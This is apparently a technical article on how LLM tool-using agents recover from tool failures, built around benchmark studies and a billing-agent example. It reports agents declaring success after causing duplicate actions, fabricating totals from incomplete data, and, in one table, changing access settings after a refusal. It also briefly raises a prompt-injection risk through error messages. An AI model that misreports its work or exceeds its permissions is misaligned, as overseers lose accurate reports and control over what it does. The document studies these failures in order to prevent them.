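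A narrower rule that retried only 429 and 503 errors left exactly-once success almost unchanged. In LIMBO, these errors always mean that the action did not run. Automatic retries are also safe if the client attaches an idempotency key.

The three production harnesses made little difference. GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated 35% to 37% of the affected actions in each of them and in the plain loop. But Li gave every harness the same instructions and limited it to LIMBO's tools where possible, and the results suggest that no harness silently repeated actions. A harness with hidden retries like the test client's would probably duplicate many more actions.

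### What the instructions change

Li's test requests ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once, which people rarely include in real use. When Li removed it, weaker models duplicated 51% of the actions whose outcome they could have checked with an immediate lookup, up from 29%. Frontier models duplicated 7%, up from 4%. For requests still in progress, the duplication rate across six models rose from 58% to 71%, and for double deliveries it hardly changed.

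Tool descriptions matter too. When Li removed every statement about how quickly lookups show new records, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in a set of matched episodes. Developers can easily add both kinds of information to their prompts and tool descriptions. Adding it makes an agent more careful, but it can't help with a double delivery.

### Reports of success after a duplicate

Agents rarely reported the duplicates they caused. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate. In 80%, it also left the list of uncertain operations empty, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to check.

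Some of these agents had no evidence of a problem. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post and got a timeout. It checked the list of posts, didn't find the post, published it again and rechecked the list. It then reported success, and the original post appeared afterwards. The report was consistent with the results the model had received, but those included the timeout, so the model could have listed the post as uncertain.

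The harness can record every timed-out write itself, without relying on the model, and list in the final report any whose outcome is still unconfirmed. For a charge, it could also check for a second payment an hour later, after the agent has finished. A later check is one of the few ways to discover that a request was delivered twice.

### A wrapper that checks before retrying

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana put the check in a code wrapper instead of leaving it to the model.

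1. Send the action with an idempotency key.
2. If the reply is a clear success or failure, return it to the agent.
3. If the result is ambiguous, pause and then check whether the intended change has happened.
4. If it has, report success. If it hasn't, send the action again with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, go round again while the limit allows.
5. When the limit runs out, report failure.

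The check has to cover the whole result, because a write that stops partway can leave an incomplete row. For an invoice, it confirms that the row exists and that the invoice number and amount are correct. A developer has to write such a check for every kind of action.

As published, the algorithm doesn't read the reply to its last resend, so anyone who copies it would need to add that step. With a limit of one retry, which Mansoor and colleagues used, it would report failure even if the resend had worked, and the billing agent would then treat a paid invoice as unpaid.

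Tests of the wrapper used two simulated tasks: activating a customer's account with a welcome message, and recording an invoice. Each combination of task, method and fault level had 25 runs, 300 in total. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after the agent had sent them.

| Task and fault level | Duplicates, retry only | Duplicates, with wrapper | Task success, retry only | Task success, with wrapper |
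|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Activate customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Activate customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Record invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Record invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

The improvement is large, but the comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit because the prompt for the retry-only agent told it to repeat failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The test also used only one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, so it doesn't show how much the wrapper would help a model that already checks. Li added a similar wrapper to four models and found almost no change in exactly-once success overall. The weakest of the four, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, improved from 59% to 62%.

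The wrapper still left duplicates in up to 20% of runs. A stable key that the service honored would have prevented them, so the keys can't have covered every repeated action. This may be partly because Mansoor and colleagues compute each key from the agent's ID, the action, its content and a block of time. The wrapper reuses the key for its own retries, but the key changes if the model calls the tool again later or with different wording.

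In a separate test on the customer task, Mansoor and colleagues compared the full wrapper with a version that checked but never retried. The version without retries succeeded in about 80% of runs and caused duplicates in 20%, while the full wrapper succeeded in 72% and caused duplicates in 28%. The test was small, but it suggests that most of the benefit comes from checking and that each retry adds another chance of error.

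A wrapper can also make a strong model less careful. Li tested one that told the model the wrapper would check before any action was repeated. When a request was still in progress, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help in 3% of episodes instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The wrapper's check was no better than the model's own at detecting a delayed request. A wrapper should therefore tell the model that the outcome is unknown, without promising to determine it.

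### Choosing a response for each action

If the service accepts idempotency keys, the harness should attach one to the first attempt and reuse it for every retry. This suits the billing agent's charge. The harness can retry automatically within its usual limits, but it must stop before the key expires.

If the service has no keys but the agent can read the result, the harness should check the result before it retries. If the service guarantees a maximum delay, the harness should wait that long before checking. The check is more reliable when the agent can recognize its own work. One method, recommended in teaching slides from UT Austin, is to put a unique marker in a pull request (a proposed code change) and search for that marker, because an older request may have the same title. The billing agent could search its database for the invoice number instead of the customer's name. Without a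 guaranteed maximum delay, some risk of a duplicate remains. That risk may be acceptable for a database row that somebody can delete later, but usually not for a payment.

If the agent has neither an idempotency key nor a way to check whether the request took effect, the safest default is to send it once. In example code for its durable execution library, AWS disables retries for a card charge but keeps them for a database write that is safe to repeat. A charge that times out then goes to a person, with a note that the card may already have been charged.

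Sending once isn't always the best choice, because a missing action can be worse than a repeated one. If *p* is the probability that the first attempt takes effect, a resend is worthwhile when

*p* × cost of a duplicate < (1 − *p*) × cost of a missing action.

Suppose 70% of timed-out requests take effect. If a duplicate receipt costs the company $1 in annoyance and a missing one costs $5 in support time, the agent should resend the receipt, because resending costs $0.70 on average and doing nothing costs $1.50. If a double charge costs $50 in refunds and complaints and a late payment costs $5, the agent should leave the charge to the clerk, because resending it costs $35 on average and leaving it costs $1.50.

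## Letting the model recover

Resending a request can't help if the request is wrong. Suppose the team that runs the accounts database renames a field from `customer_id` to `account_id`, and nobody updates the billing agent. The next time the agent tries to record an invoice, the database rejects the call and returns the message "Unknown field customer_id. Valid fields: account_id, amount, due_date." The harness has rules for timeouts and rate limits but none for this error, so it adds the error message to the conversation and calls the model again.

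The model can now repeat the call, which will fail again, or replace `customer_id` with `account_id` and call again, which fixes the problem. It can also try another route, such as a different tool that records invoices, or stop and tell the user that it couldn't record the invoice. Changing the call is clearly best here, and no programmer had to foresee the new name, because the error message contains it.

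With a vaguer message, such as "Invalid request", the model could still list the table's fields and look for one that fits. But it would have to guess that `account_id` means the same as `customer_id`. If the database used `account_id` for bank accounts, the model might save the invoice under the wrong number without getting an error.

The correction also lasts only as long as the conversation, unless the agent keeps a memory between runs. Without one, the model uses the old field name again in the next run. An extra turn in a long conversation costs 15 cents, as calculated earlier, so repeating the correction for 500 invoices a month would cost about $75. The harness should log the errors the model resolves so a developer can update the tool's description.

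### How often agents recover unaided

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents resolve their own errors. Its dataset, ReInBench, was built from 1,259 recorded runs of agents that operate websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors in each run, and three researchers checked every label.

Besides failed tool calls, the dataset includes misread instructions, clicks in the wrong place and loops in which the agent makes no progress. In one run, an agent searching for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem at the next step, and three steps later it reopened the airline's website to continue the search.

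The agents resolved 725 of the 1,403 errors, or 52%, without outside help.

| Model and tasks | Runs | Errors | Errors resolved | Unresolved errors per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 49 |

Kimi K2.5 resolved a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but it left slightly fewer unresolved per run because it made fewer errors. Recovery rate alone is therefore a poor measure of an agent's reliability.

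The rate was 54.8% across the three desktop agents. The lower web rate comes from a single agent on a different set of tasks, so it doesn't show that web tasks are harder or that GPT-5 recovers badly. The web recordings also lacked screenshots, which may have made some recoveries impossible to confirm.

The makers of all four models have since released newer ones, which may do better. On the desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 20.6 percentage points more of them than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

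Changing the model can also change which tasks an agent gets stuck on. Duan and colleagues looked at tasks where all three desktop models made errors and at least one model resolved all of its errors. All three models did so in only 7.8% of these tasks, and just one did in 52.9%. A team that switches to a model that does better on average may therefore find new failures in tasks that used to work.

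### How long to wait

Most recoveries were quick, with a median of two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps. Agents that noticed an error usually did so within about one step, but the time they took to fix it varied much more. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent showed no sign of having noticed the error and fixed it in the course of its ordinary work.

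These figures help a designer decide how long to let an agent try. A new desktop error has a 54.8% chance of being resolved at some point, and at least half of the recoveries happen within two steps. If the error is still there after two steps, the chance that the agent will ever resolve it is therefore at most about

(0.548 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.548 × 0.5) = 0.38.

Waiting is still reasonable at that point if each step is cheap and harmless, but less so if the agent is changing customer records.

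Duan and colleagues also tried to predict, when an error occurred, whether the agent would resolve it. Their system, ReCoF, receives the task and up to five recent steps, including screenshots. Several small classifiers, trained on past errors and their outcomes, estimate the chance that the error will persist. A language model separately judges whether the agent will recover, and ReCoF combines that judgement with the classifiers' estimates.

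| Desktop agent's model | Correct predictions, language model alone | Correct predictions, ReCoF | Share of lasting errors that ReCoF caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.0% | 73.8% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.2% | 76.5% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.3% | 77.1% | 58.9% |

The extra classifiers barely increased the number of correct predictions for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents recovered without help from about three in ten of the errors that ReCoF flagged as lasting, so a system that intervened on every warning would interrupt many agents unnecessarily. The test also supplied the step where each error occurred. A deployed system would have to find the errors first and would probably miss some.

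Duan and colleagues didn't intervene in any run, so they can't say whether help would have rescued the agents that ReCoF flagged. Some of those errors may have been impossible to fix, but if a short hint could have fixed others, it would be worth interrupting some agents unnecessarily.

### Recovery and the rest of the task

Among 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they resolved every error, 18.0% when they resolved only some, and 20.6% when they resolved none. One remaining error can be enough to make a task fail, such as when a billing agent corrects an invoice's amount but leaves the wrong due date. The comparison doesn't prove that recovery causes success, because a difficult task is likely to produce both unresolved errors and failure.

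Agents may also learn from a recovery within the same run. After recovering from one error, they resolved 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types. An agent that has found `account_id` in one rejected call could use it in the next. But some types of error are easier than others, and an agent that has resolved one error has shown it can handle that type, so some of the gap would exist even if agents learned nothing.

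### Errors that look like success

An agent that puts an invoice under the wrong customer gets a success message, so nothing prompts it to recover. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested how well models handle such errors. They had ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) attempt tasks in three simulated settings: telecom and banking customer service, sequences of function calls, and personal apps such as payments. They then picked 129 errors that had left something wrong, such as roaming switched on for the wrong phone line, and saved the system's state just after each one.

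Twelve models continued from these saved states, usually with another model's conversation as their history. Each received one of four levels of help: no help, a notice that an earlier action was a mistake, the location of that action, or a plan for repairing it. A recovery counted as full only if the model corrected the error, finished the task and left everything else intact. In the customer-service tasks, the model also had to tell the user about the error.

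| Help given | Corrected, GPT-6.1-sol | Fully recovered, GPT-6.1-sol | Corrected, all models | Fully recovered, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Location | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol did best, although it ran only on the customer-service and function-call tasks. Most models did equally well whether or not they were told where the error was, so noticing it can't have been the only difficulty. They also had to work out how to undo it. In the billing example, "delete record 812 and create it again under customer 4417" would probably help most of these models more than "the invoice you recorded at step 5 was wrong".

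These percentages understate what the models could do, because Dokme and colleagues proved 15 of the errors impossible to fix and didn't establish whether another 57 could be fixed. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 43% of the 37 customer-service and function-call errors with a known fix, and fully recovered from 32%. With a plan, it corrected 81% and fully recovered from 54%.

Newer models may be improving quickly at correcting errors. Dokme and colleagues gave two OpenAI models three attempts at each of 18 customer-service errors with a known fix. Without help, GPT-5.5 succeeded in none of its 54 attempts and GPT-6.1-sol succeeded in 27. When given a plan, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 29 and GPT-6.1-sol in 49. Both models ran at a low reasoning setting, so a higher one might have given better results.

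GPT-6.1-sol also told users about errors much more often. Without a plan, it did so in 74% of its customer-service runs, compared with at most 6% for any other model in the main comparison.

Ordinary measures of task success can miss uncorrected errors. In 40 of the 84 successful runs with personal apps, the original error was still there at the end, and in some of them a duplicate payment remained. Models with a plan corrected the error in 84 function-call runs but later undid the correction in 13 of them.

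Some mistakes cannot be fully undone. In one run, a user asked a model to add a company to a list of stocks to watch. No watchlist function was available at that point, so the model placed an order to buy a share instead. The trading system could cancel the order but not remove it from the records. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 function-call runs step by step and found that the mistaken action itself made a full correction impossible in nine. In another 14, a correction was still possible at the end of the run. A designer can let the model recover from correctable errors but has to prevent those that can't be fully corrected, for example by requiring approval before the action.

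The gap between ReInBench's 52% and *SecondChance*'s 2% comes largely from the errors each study counted. Agents that work through a screen can often see that a page is wrong, and ReInBench also counted errors that disappeared during ordinary work. *SecondChance* kept only errors that left lasting damage, most of which another model had made. A rejected field name is easier to recover from than either kind of error, because the error message arrives right after the mistake and points to the cause.

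### How models respond to an explicit error

Some models don't use the solution even when an error message contains it. Woo and colleagues gave open models made-up conversations in which a tool call had just failed, and recorded what each model did next. The tools only looked things up, so repeating a call was always safe.

| Model | Repeated the call after a temporary error | Corrected the call when the error contained the fix | Stopped after an error it couldn't fix |
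|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 48% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 13% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 38% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42% | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 23% | 100% |

Most of these models seem to respond to every error in the same way. The Qwen models often stop, whether or not the problem can be solved, and Llama-3.1-8B nearly always makes another call. Their perfect or near-perfect scores therefore aren't evidence that they interpreted the error correctly. Only Gemma 4 12B did well both at correcting a call and at stopping when the error couldn't be fixed.

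The billing agent's renamed field belongs in the middle column, because the message contains the right name. With Qwen3-8B, the agent would probably give up on the invoice.

A short hint made a large difference. Woo and colleagues added one sentence to the tool's result, telling the model that the call couldn't succeed as written and to use the corrected value. All eight models then corrected the call in at least 87% of cases. A similar hint after temporary errors worked less consistently, raising Qwen3.5-9B from 30% to 97% but Qwen3-8B only from 0% to 8%.

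Because the hint gives the model the right kind of response, these scores measure how well the model follows advice, not how well it diagnoses an error on its own. The harness can provide the hint only if it has already identified the kind of error.

More detailed error messages can have a similar effect. Woo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ray and Goyal in which listing the allowed alternatives in error messages raised one model's successful repairs from 14 to 36 out of 50 tasks. The database's "Valid fields" list in the billing example also shows the model its allowed alternatives, and a tool developer can add such a list without changing the agent.

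### Five ways to present the same error

In a second study, Woo and colleagues tested whether it matters where the model finds the error. They presented the same failures in five ways to 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The "note" in the table restates the failed call, its arguments and the error.

| Presentation | Failed call and its result | What the model also sees |
|---|---|---|
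| Unchanged | Kept | Nothing |
| Hint in the result | Kept | A hint at the end of the tool's result |
| Rewritten request | Removed | The note and hint, added to the user's request |
| New message | Kept | The note and hint, in a new user message after the failure |
| Removal with a new message | Removed | The note and hint, in a new user message |

In the earlier study, rewriting the user's request led all eight models to repeat the call after every temporary error, which initially made it look like the best option. But it also led Llama models to keep calling tools after errors they couldn't fix. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases when the conversation was unchanged, 2% when the request was rewritten, and 100% when the failed call was kept and a new message was added after it.

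For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the structure of the conversation had more effect than the wording of the instructions. The model still called a tool in all 60 conversations after Woo and colleagues added the instruction "Do not call any tool again." When they kept the failed call and put a new user message after it, the model stopped in 59 of 60.

A harness that deletes failed calls to save space could therefore cause a Llama agent to loop. Keeping the failed call and adding a new message avoids this, but the benefit depends heavily on the model. Excluding the two Llama models that had the stopping problem, this method did no better on average than rewriting the request, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with this method.

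The made-up conversations were short, so Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 points in real sessions with a coding agent. They tested one smaller and one larger Qwen model. With the conversation unchanged, the models chose a correct action about 21% and 23% of the time. Adding a message with the note and hint raised this to 56% and 58%. The real sessions were harder even with help, perhaps because a long history gives a model more ways to go wrong.

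### Testing the new message on whole tasks

In a third study, Woo and colleagues built the new-message method into the software that runs the model. The software first had to use the fixed word lists described earlier to recognize each error. On ToolMaze, the benchmark of tool failures, the method raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points with smaller models and 10.5 with larger ones. Most of the smaller models' gain came from temporary errors, on which Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 3% to 43%.

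The word lists limited the improvement because they produced no hint for about two thirds of ToolMaze's explicit errors. The client program that had access to the exact kind of each failure did better, even though it put its hints in the tool's result, where they had worked less well in the earlier tests. Identifying the failure correctly probably mattered more than where the hint appeared.

The method had no measurable effect on Loud/Quiet, a benchmark of longer tasks with both visible and hidden failures. A better response to one error may not change the result of a long task where other things can also go wrong.

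Woo and colleagues then tested a coding agent on six small tasks with two Qwen models. When the data service refused access, the agent reported this in all 12 runs with the new message and in 7 of 12 without it. With the message, the agent also sent the service only one request per run, compared with averages of 7.7 and 3.8 for the two models without it. When the errors were temporary, the larger model did better with the message, but the smaller one completed fewer tasks. Six tasks are too few to tell whether that decline was due to chance.

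Putting error text in a user message also creates a security risk. Models generally give a user's words more weight than a tool's output, so an attacker who controls a website's error messages could use them to give the agent instructions. Woo and colleagues raised this problem but didn't test it. A harness can reduce the risk by writing its own description of the error instead of copying the tool's text.

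All of these models are open and fairly small, so newer commercial models may behave differently. In Li's tests of repeated actions, for example, frontier models usually checked whether an action had gone through before trying again. A developer can test the agent's own model by giving it each familiar error a few dozen times and counting how often it responds in each way.

### Asking the model to reflect

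Developers can also ask a model to think about what went wrong before it continues. The best-known early method is Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues, 2023), in which the model writes a reflection on a failed attempt and uses it in the next one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) cast doubt on reflection without outside evidence. Dokme and colleagues explain that a model can reconsider its answer without reliable feedback and still fail to correct it.

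A rejected tool call is outside feedback, so this criticism applies less to the renamed field than to an invoice saved under the wrong customer. With the invoice, the model has only its own conversation to go on, and asking it "are you sure?" adds no new facts. The agent would do better to look up the saved record and compare it with the original request.

Reflection may not help much even when failures are visible. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) compared a Reflexion agent with a plain agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. Both worked on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping while a test program caused faults such as timeouts and rate limits.

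| With 15–20% of tool calls failing | Plain agent | Reflexion agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faults encountered | 47 | 52 |
| Faults recovered from | 38 (80.9%) | 35 (67.3%) |
| Extra tool calls per fault | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Drop in success compared with no faults | 7.5 points | 10 points |

Gupta suggests that the plain agent did better because it simply tried again. That makes sense for a timeout or a rate limit, which has no deeper cause to find. An agent that reflects on a dropped connection may decide to change a request that was fine.

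The evidence for this is weak. If the two agents recovered equally well, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The tests also used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now old. Many current models reason before each action without being asked, so a separate reflection step may now help or hurt less.

### Training a model to recover

Models learn to use tools largely from examples, and an agent trained only on successful runs has had no examples of what to do after an error. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained four open models on failures as well. They took recorded runs from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks, and inserted errors such as timeouts and malformed results. GPT-5 then rewrote each run from the point of failure to include a suitable recovery, producing more than 50,000 examples.

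Training minimizes a measure of how badly the model predicts the text of these examples:

L = L_SFT + λ × L_rec.

L_SFT covers whole runs, while L_rec covers only the text that follows a "Recovery" label. Recovery steps count in both terms, so training gives them extra weight, set by the constant λ.

When a tool fails, the system also helps the trained model by searching a collection of just over 55 example failures for the most similar one and applying the response stored with it. Vuddanti and colleagues measured the share of failures each model recovered from, with and without this lookup.

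| Model | Untrained | Trained, without lookup | Trained, with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

Training raised recovery by 27 to 38 percentage points, and the lookup added another 15 to 31. For Llama, the lookup contributed more than training. Since people prepared the lookup's list of failures and responses in advance, it closely resembles a set of recovery rules. The best results in the table therefore come from combining rules with model recovery.

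The scores may overstate how well the models would recover in real use. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries in the training examples, simulated the tools and graded the results, so a model could do well partly by learning the kind of recovery that GPT-5 prefers. It is also unclear how well the method handles unfamiliar errors. Vuddanti and colleagues report a separate test with errors missing from the lookup table, but its recovery rates match those of the main test to one decimal place for all four models.

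Recovery also took more steps. Gemma averaged about 3.2 per task after training and 2.1 before, although this is partly because the untrained model stopped early on many tasks without finishing them.

A developer who uses a commercial model through an API often can't retrain it this way, but can still build the lookup. For the billing agent, one entry might pair any "unknown field" error with advice to read the current list of fields and correct the name. Woo and colleagues' results suggest that this would help untrained models too, since a single sentence of advice was enough for most of the small ones to correct their calls. The entry would keep working whenever somebody renames a field.

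## How model recovery goes wrong

When no recovery rule matches an error, the run usually stops and someone notices the error. A model that handles a failure badly may still finish the task and report success, so a team often has to read the log to discover the problem. The billing agent could fail in four ways, each of which leaves a different sign in the log.

| Failure | Example | Sign in the log | Remedy |
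|---|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | The agent accepts a wrong exchange rate | A successful result that conflicts with an earlier result or a known limit | Check results in code as they arrive |
| Fabrication | The agent reports a total for invoices it couldn't read | A figure in the answer that no tool returned and no calculation produces | Compare the answer with the tool results before sending it |
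| Repeating without progress | The agent searches for one customer under eight spellings | Several calls in a row to one tool, with nothing new in the results | Limit unsuccessful attempts, even when the arguments differ |
| Exceeding permission | The email service refuses access, and the agent changes the access settings | A refusal, then a change to access or to data outside the task | Stop after a refusal, and give the agent only the permissions it needs |

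### Not noticing a wrong result

Suppose the billing agent converts a €500 invoice to dollars. The correct rate is 1.17, but the currency tool returns 1.47 with a success status. The agent then charges the customer $735 instead of $585. It can't recover unless it detects that the rate is wrong.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice such errors. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated services, such as a trading account and a travel booking system. In most of the 1,920 trials, Kraishan injected one fault. Three of the four kinds of fault gave an explicit error. The fourth returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing. A language model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a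 problem.

| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% |
| "Tool unavailable" error | 91.2% |
| Error caused by a renamed parameter | 91.2% |
| All explicit errors | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct value | 26.8% |

In the last row, agents described a problem in about a quarter of the trials where the call had worked, so the wrong value itself probably accounts for only about 32 of the 58.8 points in the row above. An agent that noticed a wrong value but didn't mention it would count as not noticing, which would make the figure too low. The judge model agreed with a person's labels in 86% of the 92 trials that both coded.

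In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu and colleagues measured how this affects recovery using ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. They ran each task without faults and with four kinds of fault. The silent faults return results in the right format but with impossible or wrong contents, such as a negative stock count. The table gives the average share of faults that nine models recovered from after a prompt warned them that tools might fail.

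| | Fault clears on a second call | Fault is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent fault | 27.7% | 17.6% |

In both rows of the first column, the agent only has to call the tool again, so most of the 54-point difference must come from agents not noticing the fault. A permanent fault also requires the agent to find another route or stop, and models often failed to do either even when they could see the error.

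Rules that react to error codes miss silent failures too, so some of the rules that replace model recovery have to check the contents of results.

### Warnings and larger models

Prompting models to check their results did not help them notice wrong values in a test by Kraishan. He added a line to the prompt of two Claude Haiku 4.5 versions, asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. They noticed 60.6% of wrong values without the line and 59.6% with it.

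The longer warning in ToolMaze, which also described ways to recover, had more effect on some models. On tasks with a temporary silent fault, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 7% to 43% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 6% to 28%. MiniMax-M2.7 didn't improve. The two benchmarks use different models and faults, so it isn't clear whether the longer wording caused the larger gains. A developer can easily try a detailed warning, but would have to test it on the model the agent uses.

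More reasoning before each action may not help either. Kraishan compared three models that reason at length with versions from the same families that don't. The reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. The comparison covered only three pairs, and a model that considers a problem in its private reasoning might not mention it afterwards.

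Larger models recover somewhat better. Among the six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 18 points in success when there were no faults, but only 5 points in recovery. These models come from different companies and differ in more than size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

### Why final results can hide the problem

A team could miss silent failures even if it tested for them. Kraishan compared the final state of each simulated service with its state after a separate run without faults. The states matched in 60.4% of trials with a wrong value. When neither run had faults, they matched in only 63.3% of cases, so by this measure the wrong values did almost no damage.

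However, the measure covers only what the agent changed. If the billing agent reads a wrong balance and tells it to the customer, the database stays as it should be, but the customer gets false information. A test therefore has to check the agent's statements as well as its actions.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites a study by Wu of one agent system in which a person reading the output was the first to catch 70% of the silent failures. In one case, the system mistook a stored error page for an article and wrote a confident analysis of it.

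### Checking each result as it arrives

Kraishan recommends validating a value when it enters the agent's context. For the exchange rate, the harness could compare each new rate with yesterday's and hold back any that differs by more than 5%. Each check takes a few minutes to write, but an agent with hundreds of tools would need hundreds of checks.

Panthi and Abdelfattah generate the checks automatically. Their program reads records of fault-free runs and looks for properties that always hold in a tool's results. For example, an amount might always be positive, the currency in the reply might always match the currency in the request, or the issue date might never be after the due date. Tests on ToolMaze used only properties learned from other tasks.

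When a result breaks one of these rules, the monitor leaves the result in place and adds a short notice naming the broken property and listing alternative tools. The agent decides what to do and may ignore the notice. In the table, the first row covers four DeepSeek and Qwen models, and the τ-bench and AppWorld rows cover DeepSeek V4 Flash. τ-bench simulates customer service for an online shop, and AppWorld simulates everyday apps.

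| Test | Tasks completed without the monitor | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze, silent faults | 35 of 320 (10.9%) | 90 of 320 (28.1%) |
| ToolMaze, silent faults, MiniMax M3 | 5 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| τ-bench, impossible order status | 6 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| τ-bench, payment total that doesn't match the items | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| AppWorld, missing or mistyped field | 25 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
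| ToolMaze, no faults (two DeepSeek models) | 74 of 114 | 74 of 114 |

The monitor helped when the fault would otherwise have stopped the agent from finishing. On the τ-bench payment fault and in AppWorld, most runs succeeded without it, so there were few failures for it to prevent. Even with the monitor, agents failed 72% of the ToolMaze tasks, which came from the harder half of the benchmark.

Most of the notice's benefit came from its list of alternative tools. A notice without the list did no better than no notice, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points. Describing the fault more precisely made no measurable difference, although the test was too small to detect a moderate one. *SecondChance* similarly found that a repair plan helped models much more than being told where the error was.

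The notices are cheap because ordinary code produces them. In one comparison, they increased the cost of the runs by 7%, or $0.13 in total, and raised completion by 15 points. Having a second model review each tool call increased the cost by 498% and raised completion by about 4 points. But that model reviewed calls before they ran, so it was poorly suited to catching bad results.

False alarms are a more serious concern. The detector flagged only 1.4% of correct results in ToolMaze, but an agent reads many results in a run. In the test without faults, 14 of 114 runs contained at least one false notice. Five tasks succeeded only with the monitor and five only without it. A billing team can expect other false alarms too. If the program learned from ordinary invoices that amounts are always positive, it would flag the first refund.

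The learned rules also cover only certain kinds of mistake. When Panthi and Abdelfattah tested them on faults modeled on Wu's real incidents and written by someone who hadn't seen the rules, detection fell to about 46%. The monitor caught 25 of the 30 faults it could recognize from a structured value, such as a number or date, but only 6 of the 27 in ordinary text. It would probably catch a negative price but miss a wrong name in a contract summary.

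### Stating an answer the tools don't support

An agent that can't get the data may still give an answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford measured how often this happens in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, small databases and a local web server, then caused nine kinds of fault. They compared each final answer with the known correct one and sorted it into one of three groups. One group, honest failure, covers cases where the agent reported a problem or gave no result.

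| Agent's model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| All 2,100 runs with faults | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated answers more than three times as often. Comparing only their rates of correct answers would hide this difference. It matters for the billing agent because a clerk can follow up on "I couldn't read the October invoices" but has no reason to question a precise but fabricated total.

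The kind of fault mattered even more than the model. Fabrication occurred in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned only part of the data, compared with 15.3% when the system refused access to a file. Of the runs with refused access, 78.1% ended in honest failure. In one run, a tool returned half the rows in a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

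That agent got its number by adding correctly, but it didn't notice that half of the rows were missing. Kaynar and colleagues count any wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact as a fabrication, so their figures combine invented values with genuine calculations from bad data. The two need different remedies, since an instruction not to invent values doesn't help an agent that treats incomplete data as complete.

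In one test, a short instruction telling agents to report missing data and never state a value they hadn't obtained from a tool reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. Fabrication fell from about 15% to 6% when agents were refused access, but rose slightly, from 38% to 40%, when they received partial data.

### Why fabrication is rarer after many retries

Kaynar and colleagues examined runs where retrying couldn't clear the fault to see whether agents make up an answer when they have tried a call several times and have no other options left.

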